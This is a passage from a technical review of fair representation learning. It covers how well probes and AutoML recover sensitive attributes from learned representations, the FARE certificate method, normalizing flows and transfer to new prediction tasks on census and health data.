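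Some pre-processing methods also need the sensitive attribute for new records. Reweighting needs it only during training, but Feldman's repair needs it for every new record because it finds each person's rank within their group. The method by Sohn and colleagues needs it too, and consumers must either have access to the trained network or send each record back to the producer.

Post-processing also requires data that the consumer has not used for training. Mosteiro and colleagues did not try it because, they argued, clinical datasets are often too small to set records aside. Training each classifier under a fairness constraint, for example by exponentiated gradient, avoids the separate correction step but requires control over the training process.

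The more basic difference is that whoever runs a classifier has to make the correction. A company that runs its own classifiers can correct each one, and the evidence from Cruz and Hardt suggests that it should try this before looking for fairer data. But a credit bureau that releases data to many banks never sees their classifiers, so it would have to rely on each bank to measure its error rates by group and apply the correction. A bank that wanted to discriminate would skip the correction.

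## Searching for the sensitive attribute with automated machine learning

A credit bureau that never sees the banks' classifiers can still test a representation before releasing it by training a probe to predict the sensitive attribute, S. The result depends on the probe, and researchers have usually tried only a few types. In 2024, Cerrato and colleagues instead used automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many combinations of preprocessing, model type and settings and keeps the best one.

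### How the search worked

They tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and ACS income data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose these two states because AutoML could predict race from the original features much better than a linear model could, so a linear probe would have missed much of the information about race.

For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times, with two thirds for training. On each split they tried 100 combinations of settings, kept the one that best predicted the label, and retrained the encoder with 11 values of γ, from 0 to 1, in

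L = (1 − γ) × (prediction loss) + γ × (fairness loss)

The representation was the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The team trained AutoML to predict S from the training group's representations and measured how well it did on the remaining third.

Eight methods, six datasets and 15 splits make 720 combinations. Tuning each one took 300 fits (100 settings with three-fold cross-validation), which accounts for most of the 225,000 fits of the methods themselves. Using 11 values of γ for each combination gave 7,920 representations. AutoML took another 110,000 fits, or about 14 models per representation. The whole experiment took about a week on four computers without graphics processors, so a data consumer could easily run one AutoML search.

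The tuning may have put some methods at a disadvantage, because the team chose the settings at γ = 0, for accuracy alone. An adversarial method might have done better with settings chosen to hide S.

### Which representations revealed S

The team measured AutoML's success by its accuracy and by its AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The paper charts the results without listing the values, but the methods fall into two groups:

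| Method | How it tries to remove S | Randomness or rounding | AutoML's success at predicting S |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalises mutual information between S and a layer of on/off units | Random units | Near chance at high γ |
| DetBinaryMI | Same penalty, without the random draws | Rounded units | Near chance at high γ |
| VFAE | Penalises differences between the groups' distributions | Random noise | Near chance at high γ |
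| ICVAE | Penalises mutual information with S | Random noise | Near chance at high γ |
| DebiasClassifier | Trains against an adversary with gradient reversal | Neither | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
| NVP | Moves information about S into one variable and sets it to zero | Neither | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Penalises differences between the groups' distributions | Neither | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
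| LFR | Uses the 2013 prototypes | Neither | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |

DebiasClassifier belongs to the same family as LAFTR. LFR is the method of Zemel and colleagues. Cerrato and colleagues read its formulas as assigning each person to a prototype at random, but the version they used, from the software library AIF360, always returned the same continuous values for the same person. Their result therefore applies to that version, and releasing a single randomly drawn prototype might have worked better.

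DetBinaryMI passed the test without any randomness in its output, so rounding can be enough. Rounding also leaves a finite number of possible outputs, which makes it easier to compute a certificate. Noise does not always work, since Deka and Sutherland recovered S with 100% accuracy from FCRL, which also adds noise.

A small trial on particle-physics data was consistent with this. As γ rose, BinaryMI's outputs became more alike for the two kinds of event it was supposed to make indistinguishable, while DebiasClassifier's outputs moved further apart.

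### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

The problem was hard to detect from the networks' own decisions. Cerrato and colleagues computed the demographic parity gap at 100 cut-offs and combined the results into one score. By this measure, the eight methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on most datasets, and a higher γ generally made decisions fairer. On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier did better than every other method, but its representation still contained information about race.

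Their explanation is that the final classifier may be weak. When S and the label are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also tends to have a small gap. A standard network ends with a linear classifier, which may miss a pattern that a random forest would find, so the gap could grow when a bank trains its own model on the representation.

Cerrato and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Gupta and colleagues' earlier results for LAFTR on Adult, where the method did well with logistic regression and badly with random forests.

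### Do one-to-one layers preserve everything about S?

The team had expected deterministic methods to fail because of a theorem. Some activation functions (the nonlinear functions that each layer applies to weighted sums of its inputs), such as tanh and the sigmoid, are one-to-one, meaning that they never give the same output for two different inputs. According to the theorem, every layer of a deterministic network with such a function satisfies

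I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

where X is the original record and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

The proof treats each layer as a one-to-one function, which only relabels the records. The entropy H, a measure of uncertainty, is then the same for Z as for X, and so is the joint entropy with S. Since I(Z; S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S), the mutual information with S is also the same for Z as for X.

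This reasoning is correct for one-to-one layers, but a one-to-one activation function does not make the whole layer one-to-one. For continuous data, the paper is wrong to assert that two different records always get different representations, even when the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. For example, a layer that adds two features gives 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1), and no activation function can separate them afterwards.

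A layer like this can remove all information about S. Suppose two independent features have the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, with averages of (1, 0) in group 0 and (0, 1) in group 1. Together, they contain a lot of information about a person's group. But their sum has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 1, so no classifier can learn anything about S from it. Taken literally, the theorem would also mean that the network's final score, a single number, contains as much information about S as the whole record.

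The theorem is more plausible for a finite set of records, because two different records will rarely get the same output. If a layer gives two yes-or-no columns the weights 1 and 0.3, the four possible records become 0, 0.3, 1 and 1.3, so a single number still identifies each record. Most of Adult's columns are yes-or-no columns once researchers have converted its categories.

But records can stay distinct and still become hard to classify. Two people from different groups might have representations that differ only in the tenth decimal place. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's accuracy can fall even when the mutual information does not, and that computers store numbers with limited precision. The theorem therefore does not determine how accurately AutoML will predict the sensitive attribute.

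The experiments also suggest that one-to-one layers are not the main cause of the leakage. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, yet a ReLU version of DebiasClassifier also did not consistently remove S. NVP discards a variable by design, so it is not one-to-one either, and it leaked on every dataset. More likely, training did not find an encoder that removed the information, even where one existed.

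### Information that only some learners can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that, unlike mutual information, depends on who is trying to use the data. For example, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text has, but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

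They start with a family of models, V, such as all logistic regressions. For predicting S from Z, the usable information is

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

H_V(S | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve using Z, and H_V(S) is the lowest without Z. A model's log loss for a person is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that person's true group. If V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information.

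In the earlier example of four points with no linear correlation, the two groups are the same size, so the loss without Z is 1 bit. Logistic regression can't improve on this, so its usable information is zero. A decision tree with two levels predicts the group perfectly, so its usable information is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that linear predictors may be able to use very little of the information that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear form.

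Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does, but it can never increase mutual information. This helps to explain why some networks in Gupta and colleagues' tests could not predict S from certain representations but predicted it easily after standard scaling. In principle, a network's first layer could do this scaling itself, so the information a consumer can use depends on which models training finds in practice, as well as on which models the family contains.

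Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, adversarial methods minimise the information that the adversary's family of models can use. They used Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health to test whether this also protects against other families. One family predicted S by a distance-weighted vote among the training records, and the other two were neural networks, with two and three layers. They trained encoders against each family and then attacked the representations with all three.

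Of the three encoders, each family usually extracted the least information from the one trained against it. In one case, a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857 on an encoder trained against the weighted vote. If S has two values, an AUC this high means that some cut-off on the network's score accepts the two groups at rates that differ by at least 0.46.

By this account, a failed AutoML search is evidence that the representation contains little information that the model types it tried can use. A producer can check such a claim, because Xu and colleagues proved that usable information can be estimated accurately from a sample if the model family is simple enough. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Mutual information is much harder to estimate when records have many features.

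### Probes that succeed after the adversary fails

Earlier research on text had found the same problem. Elazar and Goldberg used a probe to recover writers' race from tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and it rose to 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had not seen in training. Using five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

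They also looked for tweets that at least nine out of ten probes classified correctly. These tweets tended to use rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. Training adjusts the encoder's treatment of a rare word only a few times, which may be why these words kept their association with one group.

The size of the representation matters too. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, and the team used adversaries to remove the clues that make this possible. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on the second sentence's representation and recorded the best accuracy:

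| Numbers in the representation | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

Always giving the most common answer would be right about 34% of the time. One adversary removed most of the clues from the smallest representation and few from the largest. Stacey and colleagues also compared linear and nonlinear adversaries. The more complex one was not always better, and the best choice depended on the type of classifier that was later trained to relearn the clues.

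In March 2026, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* reported leakage that even a logistic regression could detect. The network predicted the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary pushed the encoder to hide each animal's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. Only sex is a sensitive attribute in the usual sense; hiding the others was meant to make the predictions work on new data.

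The adversary had several layers. Each training step updated it five times and updated the encoder twice to hide the attributes. After this training, logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its balanced accuracy mostly fell as the team gave the adversary more weight, but not steadily.

The paper suggests two causes, and the more convincing one is that some of the attributes are correlated with age. If one dataset contains mostly old mice, for example, an encoder that keeps information about age will also keep some information about the dataset. The other cause, limited adversary capacity, is unlikely to explain why a network with several layers missed a pattern that a linear model could find.

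### When leakage makes decisions unfair

A natural objection to all these tests is that a probe learns to predict S, while a bank's classifier learns to predict something else. Information about S makes unfair decisions possible, but the bank's classifier may not use it. If the rest of the representation already contains everything relevant to the label, a classifier gains no accuracy by also using S.

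Even when S helps to predict the label, the same representation and label can lead to very different decisions, depending on the cut-off. On Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income. Suppose a representation revealed a person's sex and nothing else. A probe would identify everyone's sex, but an income classifier with the usual 50% cut-off would predict a low income for everybody, so its demographic parity gap would be zero. A lender who accepted everyone with a predicted probability above 20% would accept all the men and none of the women, giving a gap of 1.

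In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models, including several versions of LAFTR, on Adult and on images of digits with coloured backgrounds. The bias mitigation methods made fairer decisions than ordinary networks did, but in many cases their representations leaked more information about S. The team suspects that the methods' loss functions work mainly by balancing results between groups. The comparison is imperfect because the team chose the best settings separately for each measure, so the figures for fairness and leakage may come from different models.

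The absence of leakage doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. Elazar and Goldberg try to prove that it does when the groups and the labels are balanced, but their proof contains a mistake. They show that the true positive rate and the false positive rate add up to the same total in both groups, then assume that each rate must also be the same in both. In the earlier loan example, where the same value of Z marked repayers in one group and defaulters in the other, the true and false positive rates were 1 and 0 in one group and 0 and 1 in the other. Both pairs add up to 1, but the rates differ as much as they can. Their proof for demographic parity is sound.

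Using AutoML to predict S is most useful against malicious consumers and for labels that nobody has collected yet, because a probe that predicts S with a balanced accuracy above 0.5 is itself a classifier with a demographic parity gap. When the consumer wants only accuracy and the label is known, having AutoML predict that label and then measuring the gaps of the resulting models would be more informative. Cerrato and colleagues used AutoML only to predict S, so their results do not show how much of the leakage would have affected an ordinary bank's decisions.

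## A guarantee that can be computed, tested on 24 classifiers

Even if every model tried fails to predict the sensitive attribute, S, from a representation, an untried model might succeed. Jovanović and colleagues designed an encoder that lets the producer estimate how well the best possible predictor of S would do, which makes the search for one unnecessary. Their method, FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), supplies a certificate with each representation. The certificate is an upper bound, computed from data, on the demographic parity gap of every possible downstream classifier, and it holds with 95% confidence. To check one certificate, they trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation.

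### Why a finite set of outputs helps

A neural network encoder usually gives almost every person a different representation, so the producer sees each value only once and cannot tell how common it is in each group. FARE has a limited number of possible outputs, called cells, with at most 200 in the experiments. If a sample puts 600 men and 400 women in a cell, the producer can estimate the cell's mix from those counts. The best predictor of S guesses whichever group is relatively more common in each cell, so the counts are enough to estimate its balanced accuracy.

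The cells are the leaves of a decision tree. An ordinary classification tree chooses splits that make the labels within each branch as similar as possible. It measures how mixed they are with the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with a positive label. The impurity is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if half do. FARE's tree minimises a different quantity, averaged over the branches in proportion to their size:

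FairGini = (1 − γ) × Gini(Y) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(S))

A split never lowers the average of the second term, and it leaves the average unchanged only if both branches have the same mix of groups as before. The term therefore penalizes separating the groups, and γ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose half of the people at some point in the tree are women and half have a positive label. One split gives two equal branches with 70% and 30% positive labels, each half women. Another gives two equal branches with 80% and 20% positive labels, but one branch is 20% women and the other 80%. An ordinary tree uses the second split because its label impurity is lower, at 0.32 rather than 0.42. With γ = 0.5, FairGini is 0.21 for the first split and 0.25 for the second, so FARE uses the first.

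Everyone in a leaf receives the same record, with the median of each numerical column and the most common value of each categorical one. The output keeps the original columns, and a person can read the rules that produced it. In one tree with six leaves, trained on US census data, one leaf covered all graduates aged 25 or over who worked in science, business or management. The tree's representation gave 75.1% accuracy in predicting income and a gap of 0.005. Always predicting the more common income class would give 68% accuracy.

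The certificate works for any encoder with a finite set of outputs, but the results depend heavily on the encoder. When Jovanović and colleagues formed the cells with k-means clustering, which groups similar records and ignores S, both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse.

### Computing the certificate

By the theorem behind adversarial methods, no classifier's gap can exceed 2 × BA(h\*) − 1, where BA(h\*) is the balanced accuracy of the best predictor of S. With a finite number of cells,

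BA(h\*) = Σᵢ P(cell i) × max[ P(S = 0 | cell i) / (2P(S = 0)), P(S = 1 | cell i) / (2P(S = 1)) ]

The producer doesn't know any of these probabilities exactly, so the procedure replaces each with a cautious estimate. It allows a total chance of error of 5%, split across the three steps.

The first step uses the training data to bound the base rates, P(S = 0) and P(S = 1), with an error probability of 0.5%. The bounds come from a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of proportions that could plausibly have produced the observed count. Reusing the training data is safe here because the size of each group does not depend on the tree.

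The second step bounds the mix of groups in each cell, using validation data not used to build the tree. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for every cell, and the cells share a total error probability of 4%. Combining the upper ends of these intervals with the bounds on the base rates gives a number tᵢ for each cell, an upper limit on the maximum in the formula. Adding cells widens the intervals because each cell holds fewer people and each interval has to meet a stricter confidence level.

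The third step bounds the weighted sum, since the producer does not know exactly what share of the population falls into each cell. It averages tᵢ over the people in the test set and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to fall below the true average. With an error probability of 0.5%, the margin is

(b − a) × √(−ln 0.005 / 2n)

where n is the number of people in the test set, and b and a are the largest and smallest values of tᵢ. For n = 10,000, the square root is 0.0163. If the groups are the same size, tᵢ lies between 0.5 and about 1, so the margin is at most about 0.008. Doubling the resulting sum and subtracting 1 gives the certificate, which means that the Hoeffding margin adds at most about 0.016 to it.

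The second step can add much more. Suppose a tree has 20 equally common cells, the groups are the same size, and each cell is 60% one group and 40% the other. The true limit on the gap is 0.2. If the validation data match these shares exactly and contain 1,000 people per cell, the upper end of each interval is about 0.65 and the certificate is about 0.30, ignoring the small margin for the base rates. With 100 people per cell, they rise to about 0.75 and 0.49.

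The procedure works for any type of downstream classifier and any data distribution, but it assumes that the records are independent draws from the population of interest. The 95% confidence applies only to one tree fixed in advance. If a producer certifies 100 trees on the same data and releases the one with the lowest certificate, the choice partly reflects luck, and the producer would need to certify that tree again on fresh data.

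For equalized odds, the producer runs the same steps separately for each label, with half the permitted error each time.

### The test with 24 classifiers

Jovanović and colleagues tested one FARE representation of the Heritage Health data. The label was an index of chronic illness, and S was whether a patient was above or below 60. A neural network with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certificate of 39.1 points.

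They then trained the 24 further classifiers on the same representation. These included neural networks with one or two hidden layers, logistic regression, decision trees, and random forests of 100 and 1,000 trees. They trained half to predict the label as accurately as possible, as an ordinary consumer would, and the other half to predict S, as a malicious consumer would.

All 24 gaps were below 39.1 points. The classifiers trained to be unfair had large gaps, as expected. Some of the classifiers trained for accuracy were also less fair than the original network, which matters more for ordinary consumers. A producer who had tested only that network would have underestimated how unfair other learners could be.

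The paper does not make clear which 24 classifiers it used. It names a support vector machine as an example, but its list of classifiers does not include one, and the list adds up to 26 models. The results appear in a chart without a table.

None of the 24 classifiers broke the limit, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The theorem already rules out a larger gap unless the sample was unlucky or the calculation was wrong, so the test mainly checks the calculation. The classifiers also differ little in practice. With so few distinct inputs, any flexible model trained to predict S will learn to guess the relatively more common group in each cell, and one trained for accuracy will learn each cell's majority label. Logistic regression may differ because it has to separate the cells with a flat boundary, and other models may disagree about cells where the labels are almost evenly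 split. This similarity is an advantage of FARE, since a consumer's choice of learner can make less difference.

A bigger concern is that the certified limit is large. At 39.1 points, it would still allow a health programme to accept 80% of one age group and 41% of the other.

### Four other learners on California incomes

In their main experiments, Jovanović and colleagues compared FARE with several neural methods on census data, using a network with one hidden layer as the downstream classifier. FARE's combinations of accuracy and fairness were similar or better. They repeated the comparison on the California income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and four other downstream classifiers: a decision tree with up to 2,500 leaves, a random forest of 100 trees, a logistic regression, and a network with two hidden layers.

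The general pattern was the same with all four. FARE came closest to the highest achievable accuracy when the downstream classifier was a decision tree, as expected, since a tree had also produced the cells. With two of the neural methods, FCRL and sIPM, a decision tree predicted income more accurately than it could from the raw data, because their encoders had already combined the columns into useful features.

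This is some of the best evidence that fairness can carry over between learners. It covers several methods and uses a larger, newer dataset than Adult. It also agrees with the tests by Gupta and colleagues, in which FCRL did about as well with random forests as with logistic regression.

However, the charts show each method's best results over many trained encoders. A method can keep its ranking even if a particular representation becomes less fair when a consumer switches from logistic regression to a forest. The main charts also leave out LAFTR because it was unstable, and its results had depended heavily on the learner in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The results therefore support transfer for some methods but not for adversarial training in general.

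### What other guarantees assume

An earlier method, *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021), also makes the best predictor of S computable. It uses a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, a sequence of reversible functions whose effect on the probability of each value can be calculated exactly. If the producer knows how common every original record is in each group, they can calculate how common every representation is in each group. The best predictor compares how common a representation is in the two groups.

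Each flow is reversible, but S can still disappear from the output because a consumer does not know which of the two flows produced it. The drawback is that the producer needs to know each new person's group to encode their record.

For categorical data, sorting gives the best reversible encoders. Suppose three types of record have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in group 1. Without encoding, the largest possible gap is 0.4. Matching the most common type in one group with the most common type in the other, and so on down the list, reduces it to 0.1. But this may match people who have nothing in common except the frequency of their records, which can make the representation less useful for prediction. The method therefore also uses a second matching that pairs only records with the same predicted label, and chooses between the two matchings at random.

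On Adult, Balunović and colleagues calculated that no adversary could predict sex from the flows' representations with more than 61.1% accuracy, and a newly trained network reached 59.6%. When the adversary was a larger network than the one used to train LAFTR, its accuracy on LAFTR's representations rose from 72.1% to 84.6%. The flows lowered accuracy at predicting income by less than two percentage points compared with LAFTR.

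The weakness of this guarantee is that nobody knows the true probability of each record, so the limit holds only for estimated probabilities. If the estimate for each group is off by up to 0.05 in total variation distance, the true gap could exceed the limit by up to 0.1. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often impossible to compute, although the limits also held on real data in their experiments. Jovanović and colleagues object that reliable estimates require restrictive assumptions about the distribution, which FARE does not need.

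A third approach lets the producer choose the limit in advance. Luo and colleagues' 2023 method and its 2025 successor release a representation only if a test on separate data confirms that limit. The 2023 method covers every classifier by using a result by Gupta and colleagues that bounds the gap in terms of the mutual information between the representation and S.

This bound was too strict to be useful. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult, the estimated mutual information had to be below 0.0044. The resulting gaps were close to zero, but losing so much information made predictions relatively poor. For the main comparison, the team relaxed the limit to 0.32, more than 70 times as high, even though they were aiming for a gap of only 0.08. The measured gaps mostly stayed below 0.08, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

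The 2025 version by Luo and colleagues replaces mutual information with a separately trained adversary. They ran it on 20 random training sets for each chosen limit and dataset, and it stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. So did FARE, while LAFTR and FCRL often exceeded the limit. But with only 20 runs, a method with a true failure rate of 20% would pass this check about one time in five.

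Luo and colleagues found that FARE's certificates were loose, often several times the limit they wanted. Their own bounds are tighter partly because they assume that their trained adversary is the best possible. Both this adversary and the downstream models in their tests were neural networks, so the tests could have missed a pattern that only a random forest would find. FARE's looser certificate is safer for a producer who does not know what learners consumers will use.

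Other recent guarantees cover fewer classifiers or allow some dependence on S to remain. *FairSSL* (2025) proves a fairness bound only for classifiers whose score is a weighted sum of the features. The 2026 bound by Shkabrii and colleagues has a similar restriction. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) derives bounds for new classifiers that replace the original one. These bounds vary with the dependence on S that remains at the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and more data may not reduce that dependence to zero.

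### The price of a certificate

Mapping many people to the same record discards detail. On the census and Heritage Health data, predictions from FARE's most accurate representations were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than predictions from the raw data. Accuracy can fall further for a label the tree was not built to predict. Pouget and colleagues later added a reconstruction loss to the tree to keep more general information.

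Allowing more leaves preserves more detail but raises the certificate. Jovanović and colleagues measured this for trees with different priorities:

| Maximum number of leaves | Priority | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fairness | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 20 | Fairness | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 |
| 50 | Fairness | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 3 | Accuracy | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
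| 20 | Accuracy | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | Accuracy | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the trees built for accuracy, going from 20 to 50 leaves improved accuracy by only 0.2 points but raised the certificate from 0.229 to 0.303, while the measured gap fell slightly. Some of the increase in the certificate is probably statistical caution, because these trees allowed leaves with as few as ten people and kept only a tenth of the training data for validation. Some may be real, because extra cells also give a malicious consumer more information to exploit.

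More data improves the certificates, which were tighter for the whole United States, with 1.4 million training records, than for California, with 166,000. On a dataset as small as German Credit, they would be almost useless. Suppose a producer has 1,000 records from two equally large groups, uses 500 for training, 300 for validation and 200 for testing, and builds a tree with three cells. Even if every cell had equal numbers from both groups, so that the representation contained no information about S, the certificate would be about 0.44.

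A certificate applies only to the population its data came from, however large the sample. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californians surveyed in 2015 and tested it on those surveyed in 2016, the results were somewhat worse. A producer can certify the same tree for a new population without retraining it, but needs a sample from that population in which people's groups are known.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed how a change in base rates alone can undo demographic parity. They trained normalizing flows and tested how well logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks could predict S from the resulting representations. At the strongest setting, the flows hid most of the information about S in the tabular datasets from all five classifiers, whose AUCs were at most 0.58 (0.5 is chance).

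In a separate experiment, they trained the flows on data in which both groups had the same share of positive labels, then tested them on data with 75% of one group's positive cases removed. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Each group's representations are a mixture of those for people with positive and negative labels, so changing the proportions in one group makes the two mixtures differ.

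Parikh and colleagues also trained flows to match the groups separately within each label, which targets equalized odds. Under the same change, the equalized odds gap of these flows stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, because each label still contained the same kind of people. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

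## When the prediction task changes as well

Most of the tests described so far used the same label to train the encoder and to judge the result. A data producer with many consumers can't expect them all to predict that label. For example, a hospital group might train its encoder with an index of chronic illness as the label, and an insurer might use the output to predict joint disease. Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that fair representations are meant for this situation and that the usual tests don't cover it.

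### Replacing the representation with one prediction

Suppose a producer trains an encoder with income as the proxy task, then trains a classifier on the representation to measure its accuracy and demographic parity gap. The producer could then release only the classifier's predictions, a single yes or no for each person, instead of the representation. A consumer who predicts income from these predictions would get the same accuracy and gap, so the published scores would not change even though all other information about each person would be gone.

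The single prediction would even be easier to certify. A consumer can use only four fixed rules: accept everyone, accept nobody, accept the people marked "yes" or accept those marked "no". The first two have no gap, and the other two have the gap that the producer already measured. Fairness on the proxy task therefore carries over to every other task here, but the data are nearly useless for those tasks. A producer who cares only about accuracy and fairness on the proxy task might as well train one fair classifier.

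The way many encoders are trained encourages this. Pouget and colleagues write the general training loss as

L = λ_f × (fairness loss) + λ_r × (reconstruction loss) + λ_y × (proxy task loss)

Many prominent methods set λ_r to zero, so the encoder gains nothing by keeping information that the proxy task does not need.

### The TransFair benchmark

To measure the consequences, the team built TransFair, a benchmark with one proxy task and four transfer tasks on each of two datasets. ACS covers 183,896 Californians with some work and income, and Heritage Health has 218,415 records. The sensitive attribute is sex in ACS and age above or below 60 in Heritage Health. The team kept only labels that a classifier could predict from the raw data with roughly 70% to 90% accuracy, at least five points better than always guessing the more common answer, and with a demographic parity gap between 0.05 and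 0.5.

| Task | Agreement with proxy label | Gap from raw data | Accuracy from raw data | Accuracy of always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS: income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| ACS: earnings | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| ACS: income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| ACS: travel time to work | 59.3% | 0.066 | 72.7% | 59.5% |
| ACS: weeks worked | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% | 73.0% |
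| Health: index of chronic illness (proxy) | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| Health: metabolic conditions | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% | 65.1% |
| Health: neurological conditions | 63.3% | 0.242 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Health: joint and spine conditions | 61.9% | 0.174 | 79.4% | 67.9% |
| Health: miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% | 61.9% |

Agreement is the share of people whose two labels match. The team treats 50% agreement as a sign that two labels are unrelated, but unrelated labels agree for exactly 50% of people only if at least one of the labels divides people evenly. Two unrelated labels with the majorities shown for weeks worked and the ACS proxy would agree for about 57% or 43% of people, depending on which answer counts as positive. The order of the tasks is therefore only a rough guide to how closely they are related.

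The ACS tasks are also a weak test of fairness, and less informative than the Health tasks, because classifiers trained on the raw ACS data already have gaps of 0.07 or less. That leaves little unfairness for an encoder to remove.

### Results on less related tasks

Pouget and colleagues tested FARE, FCRL, the normalizing flows of Balunović and colleagues (FNF), CVIB and sIPM-LFR. CVIB limits the mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attribute, while sIPM-LFR compares the two groups' representations using a restricted family of functions. The team trained every encoder using only the proxy label, then trained a separate neural network for each task and recorded its average accuracy and largest gap over five runs.

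All five methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks, such as predicting earnings and metabolic conditions, but their trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were much worse on weakly related tasks. On the Health data, some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than the raw data did. The paper shows these results only in charts.

When trained directly on each transfer label, FARE achieved a reasonable trade-off for all of them, so the weakly related labels were not inherently too hard. The ranking of the methods also depended on the task. FARE seemed best overall on the proxy tasks, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on some other tasks, including travel time to work.

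Removing information about age can make decisions depend more on age, for example when the encoder discards what a consumer needs but keeps some information about age. Suppose a blood test identifies a disease perfectly, and 60% of older patients and 40% of younger patients have it. With raw data, the classifier uses the blood test and has a gap of 0.2. Suppose an encoder trained for another task drops the blood test but keeps a signal that correctly indicates the age group of 70% of patients in each group. If the groups are the same size, 54% of patients with the "older" signal have the disease, compared with 46% of the rest. The most accurate classifier therefore predicts disease for everyone with the "older" signal, which doubles the gap to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and lowers accuracy from 100% to 54%.

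### Adding a reconstruction loss

One remedy is to train the encoder to keep more of the original record. For FARE, Pouget and colleagues replaced the proxy task loss with the average squared distance between each record and the mean of all records in its leaf. The tree then tends to group similar people together, whatever a consumer wants to predict. They also trained versions of sIPM-LFR and CVIB with a reconstruction loss and no proxy label.

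The change clearly helped FARE on tasks weakly related to the proxy but hurt it on closely related ones. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but their representations were still not useful for others, such as miscellaneous conditions. The team suggests that combining the two losses may often work better than using either alone.

FARE's improvement also had a drawback, because the reconstruction version used up to 12,800 leaves, whereas the original used at most 200. With the team's usual validation share of 30%, a tree with 12,800 leaves would have only about four people per leaf for estimating the mix of groups. The team notes that the certificate generally can't be computed above 200 leaves. The versions of FARE that keep the most detail for unknown tasks therefore lose the guarantee that would have covered those tasks.

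### Why the theorem still holds

None of these results contradicts the bound on the demographic parity gap, which holds for every label a consumer might predict for the same population. A small gap on the proxy task is much weaker evidence than a small bound, because it describes only one of the classifiers someone could train.

Jovanović and colleagues' 2023 test of FARE on five unseen Health tasks illustrates the difference. They trained many representations and, for each task, reported the highest accuracy they could reach with a measured gap of at most 0.20 or 0.05. The table also gives the chosen representation's certificate and, where TransFair includes the same label, the accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

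| Condition group | Guessing the majority | Accuracy with gap up to 0.20 | Certificate | Accuracy with gap up to 0.05 | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (miscellaneous) | not reported | 79.3% | 0.73 | 78.7% | 0.57 |
| Neurological | 71.4% | 73.2% | 0.72 | 72.1% | 0.43 |
| Joint and spine | 67.9% | 74.4% | 0.55 | 69.5% | 0.12 |
| Metabolic | 65.1% | 69.8% | 0.48 | 66.1% | 0.12 |
| Miscellaneous | 61.9% | 67.4% | 0.48 | 63.0% | 0.12 |

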